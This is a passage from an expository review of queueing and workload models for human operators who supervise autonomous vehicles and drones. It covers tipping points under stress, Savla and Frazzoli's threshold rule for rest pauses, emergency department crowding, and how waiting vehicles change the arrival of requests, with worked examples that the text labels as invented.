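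At 1.8 arrivals a minute, the stable backlog rises to 6.1 and the tipping point drops to 15.3. The margin between them shrinks from 15.4 tasks to 9.2, so the 14 extra tasks would now push the backlog past the tipping point. At 1.95 arrivals a minute, the stable backlog is about 7.9 and the tipping point about 12.4, a margin of 4.5 tasks. At 2 a minute the two points merge, and any disturbance that adds to the backlog starts a collapse. Rudolph and Repenning's drawings for low, medium and high utilization follow the same pattern.

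The tipping point also changes the outcome of the earlier example, in which an operator with a fixed capacity of 2 tasks a minute needed 40 minutes to catch up after a ten-minute burst of 4 tasks a minute. On the invented curve, the operator also never completes more than 2 tasks a minute, so the burst adds at least 20 tasks to the backlog. That leaves more than 24 waiting, which is past the tipping point. The operator would recover only if the burst lasted no more than about seven minutes.

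A shorter deadline lowers the tipping point. If the operator wanted to clear the waiting tasks within two and a half minutes instead of five, each waiting task would cause twice the stress. At 1.5 arrivals a minute, the tipping point would then fall from 19.6 tasks to 9.8. If the model is right, a manager who responds to a backlog by insisting on faster answers could push the team past its tipping point even if no new tasks arrived.

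### The 2002 simulations

Rudolph and Repenning started their simulations with arrivals equal to completions, then raised the arrival rate for one minute. After a 100% increase, the backlog rose sharply, completions rose above arrivals, and the backlog returned to its starting level after dipping slightly below it. The dip occurred because the model includes a delay before people notice that the backlog has changed. After a 120% increase, completions also rose at first, but stress kept building and completions began to fall. At about minute seven they dropped below the arrival rate, and the backlog then grew without limit.

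In their other experiments, arrivals averaged 10 a minute. At that rate, the two bursts differ by only two interruptions. Further simulations confirmed that an arbitrarily small difference in burst size can lead to collapse instead of recovery.

They then let arrivals vary continuously around the average of 10 a minute. With a standard deviation of 1, the simulated organisation coped, although arrivals rose noticeably around minute sixty. With a standard deviation of 2 and the same average, that rise pushed the backlog past the tipping point, and performance collapsed within a few minutes. Quiet spells don't compensate for busy ones in this model, because a lull only returns the backlog to its stable level or a little below, and the backlog doesn't recover once it has passed the tipping point.

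Because the results of two runs could be due to chance, Rudolph and Repenning repeated the simulation 1,000 times at each of twelve standard deviations, from 10% to 50% of the average arrival rate. The average time to collapse fell roughly exponentially as variation increased. At 10%, the time to collapse ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes (more than ten days).

That lowest level, a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, is the same as in the run where the organisation coped. So the calmer organisation was not safe from collapse, and was lucky not to collapse before the run ended. In the model, more variation makes collapse happen sooner, but collapse is possible without it.

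The invented example behaves similarly when arrivals and completions are random, as in the simple queue in the background section. Starting from its stable level, the backlog takes about ten hours on average to first reach the tipping point at 1.5 arrivals a minute, but just over an hour at 1.8. A healthy operator could handle this 20% increase in work indefinitely if tasks came at even intervals. With random timing, reaching the tipping point goes from being rare to happening several times per shift.

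These results follow from the assumptions, so the simulations cannot show whether real operators have such a curve. If they do, the simulations suggest that average workload is a poor predictor of the risk of reaching the tipping point.

### Tasks that expire

The premise that unfinished tasks stay in the backlog suits Rudolph and Repenning's model, which they limited to interruptions that people must resolve to survive, physically or socially. For example, pilots have to keep the aircraft flying, and a candidate giving a job talk has to answer the audience's questions. The model excludes e-mail that merely interrupts someone's research.

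Many requests from autonomous systems do not meet this condition. A driverless car's request, for example, can lapse before anyone answers it. Suppose that each waiting task in the invented example lapses after 30 minutes on average. With 30 tasks waiting, one a minute would lapse, in addition to those the operator finishes. At 1.5 arrivals a minute, tasks would leave faster than they arrived at every backlog above the stable one, so there would be no tipping point.

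If tasks lapse after an hour on average, the tipping point rises from 19.6 to about 26 waiting tasks. Beyond it, the backlog grows until it levels off at about 90, where tasks lapse as fast as they arrive and the operator finishes almost none. The operator finishes so few because the invented curve falls almost to zero, but a curve with a milder decline can also have a second stable state.

Queueing theorists have studied such double states in detail. Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov (2015), in *Service Systems with Slowdowns*, took a standard call-centre model, in which callers hang up if they wait too long, and made service slow down when the system is congested. Selen, Adan and colleagues (2015), in *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems*, describe how such systems alternate between a state with few or no callers waiting and one with a long queue, where as many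 callers arrive as are served or give up. A waiting room with a fixed number of places has a similar effect to callers hanging up, because it turns newcomers away when it is full.

In this theory a bad state can last a long time but need not be permanent, because the queue is bounded and a chance run of few arrivals can return the system to its good state. Rudolph and Repenning's organisation cannot recover this way, because its backlog grows without limit. The difference depends entirely on whether waiting tasks can leave unserved. For a manager, though, a queue in which most requests expire may be as bad as one that keeps growing, depending on what happens to a vehicle or patient whose request nobody answered.

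Dong and colleagues found that a large team can still combine short waits with high utilization if its speed depends only weakly on the load. *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (2025) models a system with two types of customer, one of which always has priority. It treats customers as a continuous flow, as the invented example does, and finds one "good" stable state without a queue and two "bad" ones with a queue. A fixed priority rule therefore does not protect a team from getting stuck in a bad state. Software engineers call a related problem metastable failure, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes as a temporary failure whose effect outlasts its cause.

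These models are better evidence that double states can occur in principle than that overloaded people cause them. Yom-Tov, Dong and Feldman list several reasons why service times depend on load in *Staffing Service Systems with Load Dependent Service Rate*. Workers change their speed in response to fatigue, pressure and experience, and a patient who waits too long may become sicker and need more care. Selen and colleagues distinguish operator slowdown, which affects everyone in service at the time, from customer slowdown, which begins with one delayed customer who then needs more time and so delays others. If records show only that service takes longer when the queue is long, researchers cannot tell whether the operator is slower or the cases are harder.

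Slowdown can also make a backlog much larger without any tipping point. Selen and colleagues calculated an example with 15 servers in which customers who had to wait took longer to serve. The servers would have been 70% busy without this slowdown. It raised the average number of customers in the system from 10.8 to 34.5, although the servers could have kept up even if every customer had been slow to serve.

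### The assumed curve

In the model, stress is the backlog divided by a constant, so pressure grows with the backlog by definition. Real operators may not respond to the count at all. An operator who sees only the current request has no direct way of knowing whether five or fifty others are waiting. Rudolph and Repenning describe people trying to keep mental track of every unresolved interruption, which requires knowing about each one. The model therefore seems to fit an open list of alarms better than a system that presents one request at a time.

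The falling branch of the inverted U is the weakest premise, since most of the evidence for the curve concerns arousal or the speed of incoming information. Rudolph and Repenning argue that coping raises the completion rate and moves the tipping point to a larger backlog, but that a large enough backlog will still overwhelm the team. People may deal with the important interruptions first, group similar ones or skip details. An organisation may centralise decisions or add staff, although the extra coordination uses up some of the gain from adding staff. They say that no evidence suggests individual coping prevents the eventual decline.

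The claim that a growing backlog slows the operator needs evidence of its own. A lack of evidence against a slowdown doesn't show that one occurs, especially at backlog sizes nobody has studied. In practice, where the tipping point lies matters more than whether it exists. A team that never has more than 40 requests waiting can ignore a tipping point at 500.

### Tenerife and the *Vincennes*

Rudolph and Repenning illustrate the model with the runway collision at Tenerife and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser *Vincennes*. In both cases, as the model requires, people faced tasks they could not ignore, had very little time, and kept receiving further demands.

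The two airliners were at Tenerife only because a bomb attack had closed the airport at Las Palmas. The Dutch crew had a strict duty-time limit. The runways were too narrow for normal manoeuvres with a Boeing 747, a cloud was drifting down the runway, and messages from the control tower were garbled or in non-standard wording. The Dutch captain took off without clearance, trying to outrun the cloud. It hid an American airliner that had missed its turn-off. None of the disruptions was especially unusual, so the case supports the idea that many ordinary interruptions can add up to a disaster.

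The crew of the *Vincennes* were fighting gunboats when the unknown aircraft appeared. One of the ship's guns jammed. Crew members listened to several radio channels through headphones, sometimes with different messages in each ear, and had to break off whenever everyone changed channels. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that the battle had already brought the crew close to their tipping point, so that a small additional demand was "probably" sufficient to push them past it.

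Neither case can test the model. Rudolph and Repenning started from the organisational theorist Karl Weick's analysis of the Tenerife accident, translated it into the model's variables, and then compared the result with accounts of other disasters, so the model will naturally fit Tenerife. Both cases were also selected because they ended badly. Crews who faced as many interruptions but landed safely are not included, and they would be needed to find out whether a threshold exists.

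Earlier accounts of the *Vincennes* offer other explanations, including cognitive bias, ambiguity in the engagement, the captain's personality and the design of the displays. Any of these could produce a fatal misjudgment at moderate workload. Ashmore (2020), in *Organizational Resiliency*, a thesis at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, again applies a cycle of disruption, stress and falling performance to the *Vincennes*, but this is another reading of the same event and adds no independent case.

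### Emergency departments

Researchers have developed the model further mainly for hospital emergency departments. Morrison and Rudolph (2011), in *Learning from Accident and Error*, used the 2002 model to explain how crises might develop there, but did not test it in that setting. They cite studies in which emergency physicians were interrupted about ten times an hour, and nurses even more often, and say that nobody had yet explored the role of interruptions in emergency department crises.

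The numbers cannot be applied directly either. The 2002 model's normal rate is 10 interruptions a minute, measured in mental steps. An operator interrupted ten times an hour would reach that rate only if each interruption involved about 60 steps.

Morrison and Wears (2011), in *Emergency Department Crowding*, built a different model, with patients, hospital beds and medical decisions. Admitted patients stay in the emergency department until a ward bed is free, and they still need some attention while they wait. Morrison and Wears simulated a ten-hour surge of patients. When the surge added five or six patients an hour and workload did not affect decisions, the department recovered slowly.

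They then assumed that doctors make different decisions when their workload exceeds its normal peak by more than 5%. Overloaded doctors admit some patients they would otherwise have sent home, and send home some they would have admitted. With five extra patients an hour, the department recovered after six or seven days. With six, crowding and waiting times kept growing after the surge ended. Either raising the threshold from 5% to 8% or adding two beds prevented the collapse.

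In this model, a tipping point can appear even if the doctors don't work more slowly, because overload leads them to admit more patients, who occupy the department and keep the workload high. The idea of a tipping point therefore depends less on the inverted U. But the relation between workload and decisions is again assumed, whereas the other values in the model came from practising emergency physicians. Morrison and Wears note that in a real department "additional feedbacks would surely intervene" at some point, so the endless growth in the model is a warning about vulnerability rather than a forecast.

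Morrison and Wears's simulations are also relevant to the 2002 model's assumption that people discover errors at once. They ran the surge with each type of wrong decision separately. Unnecessary admissions kept patients in the department and set off the vicious cycle. Premature discharges eased the crowding for a while, even though some of those patients came back, because they were away when it was worst.

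The delay before an error returns can therefore determine whether it contributes to a collapse. A case that comes back while the backlog is still long adds to the overload, but the operator can handle it without rushing if the backlog has already cleared. *When to Use Speedup* (Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar, 2014) studies this trade-off in service systems where customers may return after hurried service. Outcomes can also be poor even when the queue gets shorter. Morrison and Wears left out the harm to patients sent home too early, and the extra work if they return in a worse state.

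A study of a real emergency department suggests why collapse is rarer than the models imply. In *Dynamics of How Adaptive Practices Bring Resilience to Emergency Departments*, Morrison observed and interviewed staff at an inner-city emergency department that kept functioning despite chronic overload. When a trauma case arrived, the doctor in charge of resuscitation moved to the trauma area, and a colleague took over resuscitation. A senior doctor from another unit came to help. Once the situation was stable, they all moved back. No protocol described this arrangement, and the staff negotiated it on the spot.

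Morrison then simulated two doctors and two critically ill patients whose condition worsens without treatment. Spending more time with a patient helped in milder cases. The doctors were more resilient when they helped each other. Matching each patient with the doctor best qualified to treat them was particularly effective, because it slowed the deterioration that causes the vicious cycle. The 2002 model includes no such help, since its normal rate stays at 10 a minute throughout. It may therefore describe a lone operator at a remote workstation better than a hospital team whose members can take over one another's work.

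## When unbroken work slows the operator: recent workload and capacity

In Rudolph and Repenning's model, waiting tasks slow the operator down. Work already done may also slow the operator, and Savla and Frazzoli (2009) model this effect in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*. In their model, if long stretches of work slow people down enough, an operator with a full queue can finish more tasks by pausing between them than by working continuously.

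### A memory of past work

The model describes the operator by a single number between 0 and 1, the state *x*, which changes over time as follows:

**dx/dt = (b − x) / τ**

Here *b* is 1 while the operator is working on a task and 0 otherwise, and *x* is a running average of how busy the operator has been, weighted towards recent minutes. It rises towards 1 during work and falls towards 0 during rest.

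The constant τ (tau) determines how quickly the effect of past work fades. If τ is ten minutes, a minute of work done ten minutes ago counts 37% as much as one done just now, and one done half an hour ago counts 5%. An operator who starts fully rested and works without a break has a recent workload of 0.63 after ten minutes and 0.95 after thirty.

A task begun at state *x* takes time S(*x*). Savla and Frazzoli assume that S is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards or is straight. S can be U-shaped, with slow work at both extremes, or it can rise throughout. They took the U shape from the Yerkes-Dodson law and from measurements on simulated drones, which they called a "loose experimental justification".

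In *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, Jog, La and colleagues (2019) survey systems whose performance depends on use. They define recent utilization separately from the effort needed to finish the waiting tasks. An operator can lower recent utilization by resting, but must complete work to reduce the remaining effort. A pause can therefore restore the operator's speed only if recent work, rather than the length of the queue, has caused the slowdown.

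### Two steady paces

Suppose equal tasks arrive at regular intervals and none is waiting. The operator finishes a task and rests until the next one arrives, so *x* rises and then falls. If *x* is back at its starting value when the next task arrives, the cycle repeats indefinitely. Savla and Frazzoli call this a one-task equilibrium. With λ as the arrival rate, it requires

**S(x) = τ · ln[1 + (exp(1/(λτ)) − 1) · x]**

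When τ is much longer than a task, *x* barely moves within a cycle, and the condition becomes much simpler:

**λ · S(x) = x**

The left side is the share of time the operator is busy, which must equal the running average *x*. The service time that keeps *x* steady, plotted against *x*, is a straight line in the simple version and a curve that bends downwards in the exact one. Because S curves upwards, it can cross either one at most twice.

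If they cross twice, the lower crossing is stable. Just above the upper one, tasks take so long that the operator is busy for a larger share of the time than *x*. This raises *x*, which lengthens the tasks further. The upper crossing is a tipping point in the operator's state, and an operator can pass it even with no tasks waiting.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculations assume that τ is long compared with a task. The service time in seconds is

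**S(x) = 20 + 160(x − 0.5)²**

A task takes 20 seconds at *x* = 0.5 and 60 seconds at either extreme. To hold *x* constant, the operator must be busy for a fraction *x* of the time, and so finishes 60*x*/S(*x*) tasks per minute, where S(*x*) is the task time in seconds.

| State *x* | Service time (s) | Tasks per working minute | Tasks per minute, including pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 26.4 | 2.27 | 0.68 |
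| 0.44 | 20.5 | 2.93 | 1.30 |
| 0.50 | 20.0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.61 | 22.0 | 2.72 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 30.0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.84 | 39.0 | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| 0.90 | 45.6 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| 1.00 | 60.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An operator who never pauses drifts towards *x* = 1 and ends up finishing one task a minute. The best pace is at about *x* = 0.61, where the operator works for 22 seconds and then rests for 14. At that pace the operator finishes about 1.67 tasks a minute, despite being idle almost 40% of the time.

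At 1.3 arrivals a minute, there are two equilibria. At *x* ≈ 0.44, each task takes about 20 seconds and the operator is free more than half the time. At *x* ≈ 0.84, the same tasks take 39 seconds each and fill most of the operator's time.

Suppose τ is ten minutes, the operator is at the lower equilibrium, and 12 extra tasks arrive at once. The operator works without a break and clears them in about 11 minutes. By then *x* has reached 0.81, which is below the tipping point, so the operator returns to the old pace.

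With 16 extra tasks, the backlog shrinks to about three after almost 18 minutes of unbroken work. By then *x* has reached 0.90, and each task takes 46 seconds, the same as the time between arrivals. The backlog then grows, slowly at first and later at a rate approaching 0.3 tasks a minute. An hour after the burst, 13 tasks are waiting.

If a colleague took over all 13 tasks at that point and the operator carried on with new arrivals, a queue would form again, because each new task would still take almost a minute. If the operator also rested for two minutes, *x* would fall below 0.84, and the operator could keep up and gradually return to the lower equilibrium.

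In this example, the operator's history matters only when tasks arrive at between 1.0 and about 1.67 a minute. At lower rates the system has a single equilibrium, and even an operator who has worked for hours without a break catches up. At higher rates, no pattern of pauses lets the operator keep up.

### The threshold rule

Savla and Frazzoli's remedy is a form of task release control. A switch between the queue and the operator releases the next task only if the operator is free and *x* is at or below a threshold. The rule drops no tasks and does not depend on how many are waiting. The best threshold is the value of *x* at which the two equilibria merge as the arrival rate rises, about 0.61 in the example.

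Suppose a manager introduces the rule an hour after the burst of 16 tasks. The operator first rests for almost five minutes, until *x* has fallen from nearly 1 to 0.61. Six more tasks arrive during the rest, bringing the backlog to 19. The operator then finishes 1.67 tasks a minute, so the backlog shrinks by 0.37 a minute and clears after another 52 minutes.

The main theorem covers equal tasks that arrive at regular intervals, and assumes that S rises steeply enough near *x* = 1. For every arrival rate up to a maximum, the threshold rule keeps the queue bounded, regardless of the operator's initial state or the initial queue length. Above this maximum, the queue grows without limit under any release rule, including rules that use the whole history.

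To prove that no rule can exceed the maximum, Savla and Frazzoli consider a schedule in which the operator handles several tasks and ends in the starting state. They cut the schedule where *x* passes the same value more than once and rearrange the pieces into cycles, each made up of one task and the rest period that returns *x* to its starting value. The total time stays the same, because resting from one value of *x* to another takes equally long whenever it happens.

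A hundred tasks take at least a hundred times as long as the shortest possible cycle. A real schedule need not end where it began, but closing the gap takes a limited amount of time, however many tasks the operator has handled. A separate argument rules out schedules in which the operator starts nearly every task almost fully rested or almost fully worn out. The backlog therefore keeps growing if tasks arrive faster than one per shortest cycle.

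The proof that the threshold rule reaches the maximum is simpler. Once the operator reaches the threshold, each task begins exactly there as long as tasks are waiting, and the cycle is shortest at that point. The queue may grow before the operator reaches the threshold, but only for a limited time and so by a limited number of tasks.

A bounded queue can still be long. When tasks arrive at exactly the maximum rate, the operator finishes them just as fast, so an existing backlog stays the same size.

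The threshold does not have to be exact. Any threshold between the two equilibria for a given arrival rate keeps the queue bounded at that rate and at all lower ones. At 1.3 arrivals a minute, the manager in the example could choose any threshold from 0.44 to 0.84, and thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 would clear a backlog equally fast. At 1.6 arrivals a minute, the range narrows to 0.54 to 0.69, so errors in measuring the operator's state matter most when the workload is close to the limit.

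### How steep the slowdown has to be

An operator who never pauses eventually works at a rate of 1/S(1). Savla and Frazzoli prove that the maximum rate under the threshold rule is higher than this if S rises steeply enough near *x* = 1. When τ is long, this means that the last percentage point of *x* must lengthen a task by more than 1%. In the invented example, it adds about 2.7%.

A considerable slowdown can fail this test. Another operator might take 20 seconds per task up to *x* = 0.5, with the time then rising linearly to 30 seconds at *x* = 1. With pauses that keep *x* at 0.5, this operator finishes 1.5 tasks a minute, compared with 2 a minute without pauses. Every pause lowers output, although tasks take 50% longer after a long stretch of work.

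Savla and Frazzoli think it reasonable to expect a steep rise for operators whose performance deteriorates quickly at very high utilization. The U-shaped formula fitted to their drone measurements easily passes the test. It predicts about one task a minute for unbroken work and about 1.76 at the best pace, a gain of almost 80%. But the measurements may partly reflect people who look busy because they work slowly, and the gain depends on the curve's value at *x* = 1, where there are hardly any measurements.

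Research on other kinds of work supports at most the general shape. According to the literature summary in *What's in a Queue?* (2026), an experimental study of how people work through a queue, the most common finding is that workers speed up when the system is busier, although they may tire and slow down again under very high loads. This does not show that the slowdown exceeds 1% per percentage point.

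Some recent models of people who take over tasks from AI systems leave out this slowdown. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) studies customer service shared between a chatbot and a human agent. In its model, the agent's chance of finishing a task in a given time slot depends only on the type of task. Under this assumption, a pause does not make the operator faster, and a backlog cannot grow further by tiring the operator.

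### Tasks of unequal size

In *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, Savla and Frazzoli extended the model to tasks of different sizes. A task twice as large takes twice as long if begun in the same state. They proved that the maximum arrival rate is higher when task sizes vary than when every task is the average size, a result they called surprising. In ordinary queues with fixed capacity, variation in task size lengthens the wait and never raises the maximum arrival rate.

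This is because *x* rises more slowly as it approaches 1, so a task twice as long does not require a pause twice as long afterwards. Savla and Frazzoli calculated a maximum rate of between 0.031 and 0.039 tasks a second, or about 1.9 to 2.3 a minute, assuming task sizes spread evenly between 5 and 45 units, a τ of five minutes and the drone formula.

In their extreme example, 99.5% of tasks take almost no time and the rest are 200 times the average size. The maximum then comes close to the operator's top speed, as if pauses took no time. They concluded that it helps to repackage work into parts as unequal as possible, and that equal parts are the worst way to divide a long job.

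This advice depends on the model's questionable assumption that the operator's state at the start of a task fixes their speed for the whole task. In the extreme example, one of the giant tasks would take about 70 minutes, and the operator would work just as fast at the end as at the beginning.

If the operator's speed instead followed *x* from moment to moment, the advantage of unequal tasks would disappear. Each stretch of work that raises *x* must eventually be matched by rest that lowers it through the same values. Over a long period, the average rate of work then equals the average of *x*/S(*x*), which can't exceed the highest value of *x*/S(*x*). In the invented example, this limit is 1.67 average-sized tasks a minute for any mix of sizes.

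The same premise explains why the original model's maximum falls as τ grows. In the invented example, the exact maximum is 1.84 tasks a minute when τ is one minute and 1.69 when it is ten. With a short memory (small τ), the operator can start each task after a brief pause and keep that starting speed even as *x* rises sharply.

### Random arrivals and speed that changes during a task

Lin, La and Martins (2019), in *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Activity-Dependent Server Performance*, drop this premise. Their model divides time into short steps, with tasks arriving at random, and gives the operator an activity level, such as a whole number from 1 to 20. The level may rise by one after a step of work and may fall by one after a step of rest. The current level determines the probability that the operator finishes the task within the step, so an operator can slow down halfway through a long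 task.

A threshold rule is again enough to keep the queue stable at every arrival rate below the maximum that any rule could achieve. Lin and colleagues can find the best threshold without knowing the arrival rate. For each possible level, they calculate the long-run rate at which the operator would finish tasks if the queue never ran empty.

Their proof holds however performance depends on the activity level, whether it falls steadily, rises, or has several peaks. The threshold rule therefore does not depend on the inverted U, which removes one objection to Savla and Frazzoli's work. However, the calculated best threshold may be so high that the operator should never pause.

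The same mathematics applies to machines, such as the solar-powered bridge sensor that motivated Lin and colleagues' work. The sensor's radio transmits less reliably as its battery runs down. Engineers can measure how the charge affects transmission, but a person's activity level and its effect on performance are both hypotheses.

A manager may also want to keep the operator's working time low. Lin, Martins and La (2020), in *Queueing Subject To Action-Dependent Server Performance*, show how to calculate the smallest share of time the operator must work to keep the queue stable, and how to design rules that come as close to that minimum as desired. In the invented example, the operator could handle 1.3 tasks a minute by working 44% of the time at the lower equilibrium, instead of 84% at the upper one.

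In *Scheduling a Human Channel*, Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018) consider an operator who has a fixed number of similar tasks and a fixed total time. They use the same equation for *x* but keep *x* between a lower and an upper limit. Spending more time on a task improves its result, with diminishing returns. The best schedule is to work without rest until *x* reaches the upper limit, then alternate rest and work so that every task ends at that limit.

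In one of their numerical examples, the operator has to complete three tasks in seven units of time, *x* starts at 0.6 and the limit is 0.85. The operator does best by working straight through, and finishes with *x* at 0.83. Similarly, the operator in the invented example can work off 12 extra tasks without a pause. Pauses help only when the operator would otherwise work long enough to cause a lasting loss of speed.

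### What the theorem leaves out

The original theorem assumes that tasks arrive at regular intervals. Savla and Frazzoli later wrote that their results extend to independent random intervals with limited variance. Neither version covers the case in which one event stops many vehicles at once. A stable queue could eventually clear the resulting tasks, but the theorem does not show how long they would wait, a question Savla and Frazzoli left to future work.

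The theorem also counts every finished task as a success. Siew added a probability of error that depends on the operator's state. For a predictable operator, a threshold rule again maximises correctly finished tasks. If errors become more common as *x* rises, this threshold is lower than the one for speed alone, because extra rest also improves accuracy.

To apply any of these rules, the software needs a value for the operator's state, *x*, which it could calculate from a log of working times if τ were known. The calculation would be wrong if time without a task is not rest. The model counts an operator as idle while they watch ten vehicles on a screen between requests, but watching may also be tiring.

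As an alternative, Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, suggest measuring the operator directly, using brain activity, eye movements or pupil width to estimate cognitive state. Even a perfect measurement of pupil width, however, would not show how much longer the next request will take. Their analysis assumes that the operator's cognitive state is known perfectly and that the operator always follows the software's recommendations. They note that it could instead treat the state as uncertain and allow for some disobedience.

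### Pausing with a full queue

Delaying a real request often does harm, but the threshold model leaves this out as long as the queue remains bounded. An hour after the burst of 16 tasks, the manager in the example can let the operator continue without a break or introduce the threshold rule. With the rule, the queue is longer for about the first 12 minutes and shorter after that. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra waiting does in those 12 minutes, and on whether the high arrival rate will last. If arrivals are about to drop below one a minute, the operator will catch up without any pauses.

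Gupta and Srivastava's model accounts for the harm from delay by applying a fixed penalty per unit of time to each waiting task. The software can recommend that the operator rest, skip the next task, or handle it with normal or high precision. High-precision work earns a higher reward but takes longer, and in their simulations it raises the operator's state almost twice as fast as normal work. The best choice depends on both the operator's state and the length of the queue. For example, an operator in a given state may do best to rest when two tasks are waiting but not when twenty are.

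A fixed penalty per task is still the same for every request. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a model of experts who review cases passed on by an AI system, uses a total congestion penalty that may rise faster than the number of cases. A pause then adds the most to this penalty when the queue is long, which is also when the operator has probably worked longest without a break. The model's experts work at a constant speed, so it does not compare this added penalty with the benefit of rest.

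Urgent requests need an exception to the threshold rule. Savla and Frazzoli assume that the operator takes tasks in order of arrival, so a car stopped on a railway crossing would have to wait through routine questions and the operator's rest pauses. In the invented example, suppose such a request arrives when the operator's state is 0.95. The rule would require more than four minutes of rest first, although the tired operator could handle the request in 52 seconds. Handling it immediately would delay the other tasks by only about 55 seconds, including the slightly longer rest afterwards.

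Such exceptions do little harm while urgent requests are rare. If most requests are urgent, the exceptions use up the pauses, and the operator's speed falls back towards one task a minute. The manager would then have to find another way to relieve the operator, such as having a colleague cover the rest. Pausing with a full queue is easiest to justify when the waiting vehicles are safe where they are. A drone that can circle for an hour can safely wait while its operator rests for five minutes, but a car blocking a fire engine needs an answer straight away.

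## How waiting systems add to the work or hold it back

In both Rudolph and Repenning's model and Savla and Frazzoli's, the arrival rate does not depend on the backlog. But a system that is waiting for an answer can change how many new requests come in. A drone circling over its target sends no more requests until someone answers it, which limits the workload. A driverless car waiting in a traffic lane can block other cars, which may then need help as well. A backlog can therefore grow by causing new requests, even if the operator keeps working at the same speed.

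### Vehicles that stop and ask nothing more

The numbers in this example and the ones that follow are invented. An operator who can finish 2 tasks a minute supervises 30 vehicles. Each vehicle needs help after ten minutes of driving, on average, and then stops until it gets an answer. With all 30 on the move, 3 requests arrive a minute, which is more than the operator can handle. But a vehicle that has stopped sends no further requests:

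**requests per minute = (fleet size − backlog) / driving time between requests**

Once 10 vehicles are waiting, the other 20 send 2 requests a minute, which is as many as the operator can finish, so the backlog stops growing. By Little's law, each vehicle then waits five minutes for every ten minutes it drives. The table, which ignores random variation, compares this fleet with a constant stream of 3 requests a minute.

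| Minutes since the start | Backlog if vehicles stop and wait | Backlog if requests keep coming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 30 |
| 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 120 | 10 | 120 |

The same effect can protect an operator who slows down under pressure. In the invented example for Rudolph and Repenning's model, 1.5 tasks arrived a minute and the operator had a tipping point at about 20 waiting tasks. With this fleet of 30, the same operator has no tipping point, because when 20 vehicles are waiting, the other ten together send only one request a minute, and even the slowed operator finishes almost 1.5.

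A large fleet offers much less protection. Suppose the same operator supervises 300 vehicles, each needing help once every 200 minutes of driving. Together they also send 1.5 requests a minute, but 20 stopped vehicles reduce that rate by only 0.1. The tipping point returns at about 21 waiting vehicles, beyond which the backlog grows until nearly all 300 have stopped. The backlog still cannot exceed the size of the fleet, but that limit helps little when a company has thousands of cars.

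A stopped vehicle limits the workload only if it is out of everyone's way. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A truck on the shoulder may deliver late, but it doesn't block the truck behind it.

### Requests that come regardless of the backlog

Alarms in a power station, unknown aircraft near a ship and patients at a hospital keep arriving even when the operator falls behind, so in a lasting overload their backlog has no upper limit.

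Many systems combine a bounded queue with an unbounded one. In the surveillance model from the background section, ten drones can have at most ten requests open, but new targets keep appearing, and waiting drones cannot visit them. Similarly, passengers keep hailing robotaxis while cars are stuck at an intersection, unless the company stops accepting new rides.

### When waiting creates more tasks

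Waiting can create more work. A caller who gets no answer rings again. An answer that comes too late no longer fits the scene, so the car rejects it and sends a new request. A stopped car blocks other cars nearby, which then send requests too. Police officers, passengers and other drivers call to have the car moved.

Let *g* be the average number of further tasks that each task has caused by the time the operator finishes it. The original tasks cause a first round of further tasks, these cause a second round, and so on. With 1.5 original tasks a minute and *g* = 0.25, the rounds add up to 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.094 + …, or 2 tasks a minute. In general, for *g* below 1:

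**total arrival rate = original arrival rate / (1 − g)**

For an operator with a capacity of 2 tasks a minute, the simple queue from the background section then gives these delays:

| *g* | Total arrivals per minute | Utilization | Mean time in the system, per task (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 75% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 83% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.875 | 94% | 8 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 100% | no limit |

The operator can keep up only if *g* is smaller than the share of time that the original tasks leave free. If those tasks take up 75% of the operator's time, *g* must be below 0.25. If they take up 95%, *g* must be below 0.05, so one extra call for every 20 tasks is enough to make the backlog grow.

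If each task causes fewer than one other on average (*g* < 1), stopping the original requests lets the backlog shrink, even when *g* is too high for the operator to keep up while requests are arriving. If *g* is 1 or more, the work continues even after the original requests stop.

A further task counts towards *g* only if it would not have come without the wait. A car that requests help at one dark intersection and then at the next has sent two original requests, however long it waited at the first. The further tasks must also reach the same operators. Ten calls to a separate telephone line add nothing to the remote agents' work unless the people who answer pass them on.

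The calculation assumes that all tasks take equally long. A ten-minute call about a blocked ambulance is as much work as twenty 30-second confirmations, so a manager estimating *g* should compare minutes of work rather than numbers of tasks. The same calculation applies to tasks that return because someone checked them too hastily, although those returns result from errors rather than waiting.

### A tipping point without a slower operator

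If *g* rises with delay, it can create a tipping point. Suppose each open task causes one further task for every 40 minutes it waits. After a four-minute wait, *g* is 0.1, and after ten minutes it is 0.25. With 1.5 original tasks a minute and a fixed capacity of 2, the backlog changes as follows:

**change in backlog per minute = 1.5 + backlog / 40 − 2**

With 20 tasks waiting, the backlog stays the same size. Each task takes ten minutes to get through the queue, *g* is 0.25, and total arrivals match capacity. A backlog of fewer than 20 tasks clears, and a larger one keeps growing. This is the second route to a tipping point, and it does not depend on the disputed inverted-U curve.

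The ten-minute burst from the background section left a backlog of 20 tasks, which took 40 minutes to clear. Here the tasks that wait during the burst cause about three more, so the burst leaves almost 23, which is past the tipping point. An hour later 32 tasks are waiting, and after two hours there are about 75, although the operator has finished 2 tasks a minute the whole time. After an eight-minute burst the operator would still clear the backlog, but it would take 87 minutes instead of 32. If original tasks arrive at 1.8 a minute, the tipping point falls to 8 waiting tasks.

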